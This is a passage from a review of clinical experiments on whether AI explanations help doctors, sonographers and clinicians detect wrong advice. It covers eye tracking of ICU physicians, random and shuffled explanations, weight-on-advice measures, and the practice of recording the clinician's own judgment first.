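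Whether the combination helps therefore depends on how often the two match. The researchers chose their cases to cover a wide range of explanation quality, so explanations at a real hospital could be better or worse overall.

### Where doctors look when advice is dangerous

If explanations help physicians reject dangerous advice, physicians should look at them more when the advice is dangerous. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 19 intensive care physicians in a hospital simulation suite. Each physician examined a mannequin, read its chart and monitor, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommended dose, either safe or deliberately extreme, with four explanations. These included the most influential features and similar past cases.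 The physicians could then change their doses.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation got an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to establish with 19 participants.

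The experiment didn't fairly test whether explanations help. For any one patient, the physicians saw identical explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so nothing in them could have revealed the danger, and physicians lost nothing by ignoring them. There was also no group without explanations, so the study can't show how the explanations affected the doses.

Physicians seem to have recognised the extreme doses of the blood pressure drug without help. Their final doses differed from the recommendation by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute when it was unsafe and 0.04 when it was safe. For fluid, the average differences were similar for unsafe and safe advice (155 and 171 millilitres per hour). Physicians rated the explanations quite useful (3.2 out of 4), but their rating of each explanation didn't match how much they looked at it.

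### Estimating a pregnancy's age

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), ten sonographers estimated gestational age from images, first on their own, then with a model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and an explanation. The explanations were based on prototypes, which are typical examples the model compares with the image. The sonographers' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the prediction, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The further reduction with explanations was not significant.

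The average also hides differences between sonographers, some of whom did worse with explanations than with the prediction alone. A hospital that introduced such a system because of the average result might not notice which staff performed worse with it. Explanations made the sonographers more confident but didn't significantly change how much they relied on the model, though with ten participants the study could easily have missed a modest effect on reliance.

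### Random explanations under time pressure

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) measured reliance more directly. Thirty-two physicians in Vienna had four hours to review the paper records of 59 critically ill patients. They estimated each patient's chance of surviving intensive care, saw a computed estimate, and then gave a final estimate. For about half of the patients, the computed estimate came with a chart of influential factors. The researchers had generated all of the chart's values at random.

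They calculated each physician's weight on advice:

$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{advice}}$$

The weight is the fraction of the distance to the advice that a physician's estimate moves, so a physician who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and ends at 46% has a weight of 0.3. The median weight was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.115). Physicians didn't change their estimate in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved halfway to the advice.

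The random charts therefore did not make physicians follow the advice more. But when the researchers later asked them how much they had trusted each system, their median rating was 7 out of 10 for the system with charts and 4 for the one without. Some physicians questioned the factors in the chart, so they may have noticed that something was wrong. The study can't show how a genuine explanation would have affected them, or whether moving towards the advice made their estimates more accurate.

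### Shuffled explanations for insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared genuine explanations with false ones. The paper's system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten most important reasons. Eight clinicians, four of them with one to three years' experience, chose doses for the same 40 patients in three rounds, first on their own, then with the recommended dose, and then with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds, and the researchers didn't point out that the patients were the same. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

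| | Average error (units of insulin) | Close to the panel's dose | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.14 | | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 81.9% | 7.79 |
| Dose and explanation | 0.89 | 84.8% | 8.49 |

The full system significantly reduced the error compared with no help. The explanations' contribution was not significant, and it could partly reflect practice, because everyone saw the explanations in the third round with the same patients. The less experienced clinicians became more accurate. The experienced ones became more confident without a significant gain in accuracy, so their confidence was not good evidence that the explanations helped them.

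For ten cases, He and colleagues then secretly replaced the explanations with false ones by shuffling which contribution was paired with which reason. Experts checked that none of the new pairs made medical sense. The recommended doses stayed the same. The researchers report that the benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for the less experienced clinicians.

This suggests that clinicians read the explanations and acted on them, which the Vienna study with random charts did not show. But the researchers measured benefit with a score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who noticed that an explanation was nonsense and became less sure, but still chose the right dose, could have counted as harmed. The experiment also leaves open whether good explanations help clinicians catch bad advice, because it only tested whether bad explanations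 spoil good advice.

The genuine explanations might be poor at helping clinicians catch wrong advice, because the researchers added penalties to bring them closer to medical knowledge. The overlap between the experts' top reasons and the system's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. For one patient, the explanation had originally treated a recent cut in the lunchtime dose, combined with a rise in blood sugar, as a reason to lower the dose, which makes no medical sense. The penalty changed it into a reason to raise the dose. But if the underlying model did treat the combination as a reason to lower the dose, the corrected explanation hid that fault.

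### What an explanation has to expose

The experiments differ in so many ways that counting those with good and bad results would mean little. Six of them differ on three features that matter for detecting over-reliance:

| | Clinicians saw wrong advice | Recorded the clinician's own answer first | Compared with unexplained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
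| Kayser and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laxar and colleagues | Not scored as right or wrong | Yes | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Not reported separately | Yes, in an earlier round | Yes |

None of the six has all three.

An explanation can expose an error only if it contains something that the clinician can check and that would look different if the advice were right. The intensive care explanations could not expose errors because they were the same for safe and unsafe doses. Pointing to the hazy patch on an X-ray cannot either, since the patch is there whether the cause is pneumonia or a collapsed lung. A statement that the patient meets a guideline's criterion can expose an error, because the doctor can look up the criterion and compare it with the record.

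Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it. Such reasoning has a better chance of exposing an error than a single sentence, because it contains more claims and shows how they are supposed to lead to the diagnosis. A radiologist can reject one step without solving the whole case. But the extra steps may not have contained the fact radiologists needed to spot the error. None of these experiments asked the system for evidence against its own diagnosis, the safeguard suggested earlier for language models.

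### Expertise, time and judging first

Checking an explanation also takes knowledge. In the insulin study, the less experienced clinicians gained most from good explanations and suffered most from shuffled ones. This makes sense because someone who doesn't know the right dose has more to learn from an explanation and less knowledge to test it against. With four people in each group, the pattern could be due to chance.

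When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in the radiologists' own subspecialties, advice with step-by-step reasoning still raised accuracy by 13.0 points over no advice. This again compares explained advice with no advice, so it doesn't show that specialists used the reasoning to find errors.

The effect of time pressure is harder to judge because none of these studies varied it. Participants in *Fool Me Once?* took 36 seconds per X-ray with advice alone and about 43 seconds with a written explanation. The extra seven seconds gave them time to read a sentence but hardly to reconsider a diagnosis. In Vienna, physicians had about four minutes per patient to make both estimates. The FDA's decision not to count on independent review in emergencies therefore seems sensible, although these experiments support it only indirectly.

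Asking clinicians for their own judgment before showing them the system's advice is a promising safeguard. In the apartment-price experiments, the harm from showing a model's coefficients disappeared when people wrote down their own estimates first. Disagreement between the clinician's answer and the system's is also a warning in itself, even without an explanation. Suppose a doctor is right for 75% of patients and the system for 80%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They agree on 60% of patients and are right about all of them. The system is right for only half of the other 40%, so the doctor should spend time on the explanation in those cases.

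In practice, difficult patients tend to mislead both doctor and software, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it is in this example. Spitzer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions clearly improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. Judging first may therefore protect doctors from wrong advice but also make them slower to accept right advice. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.
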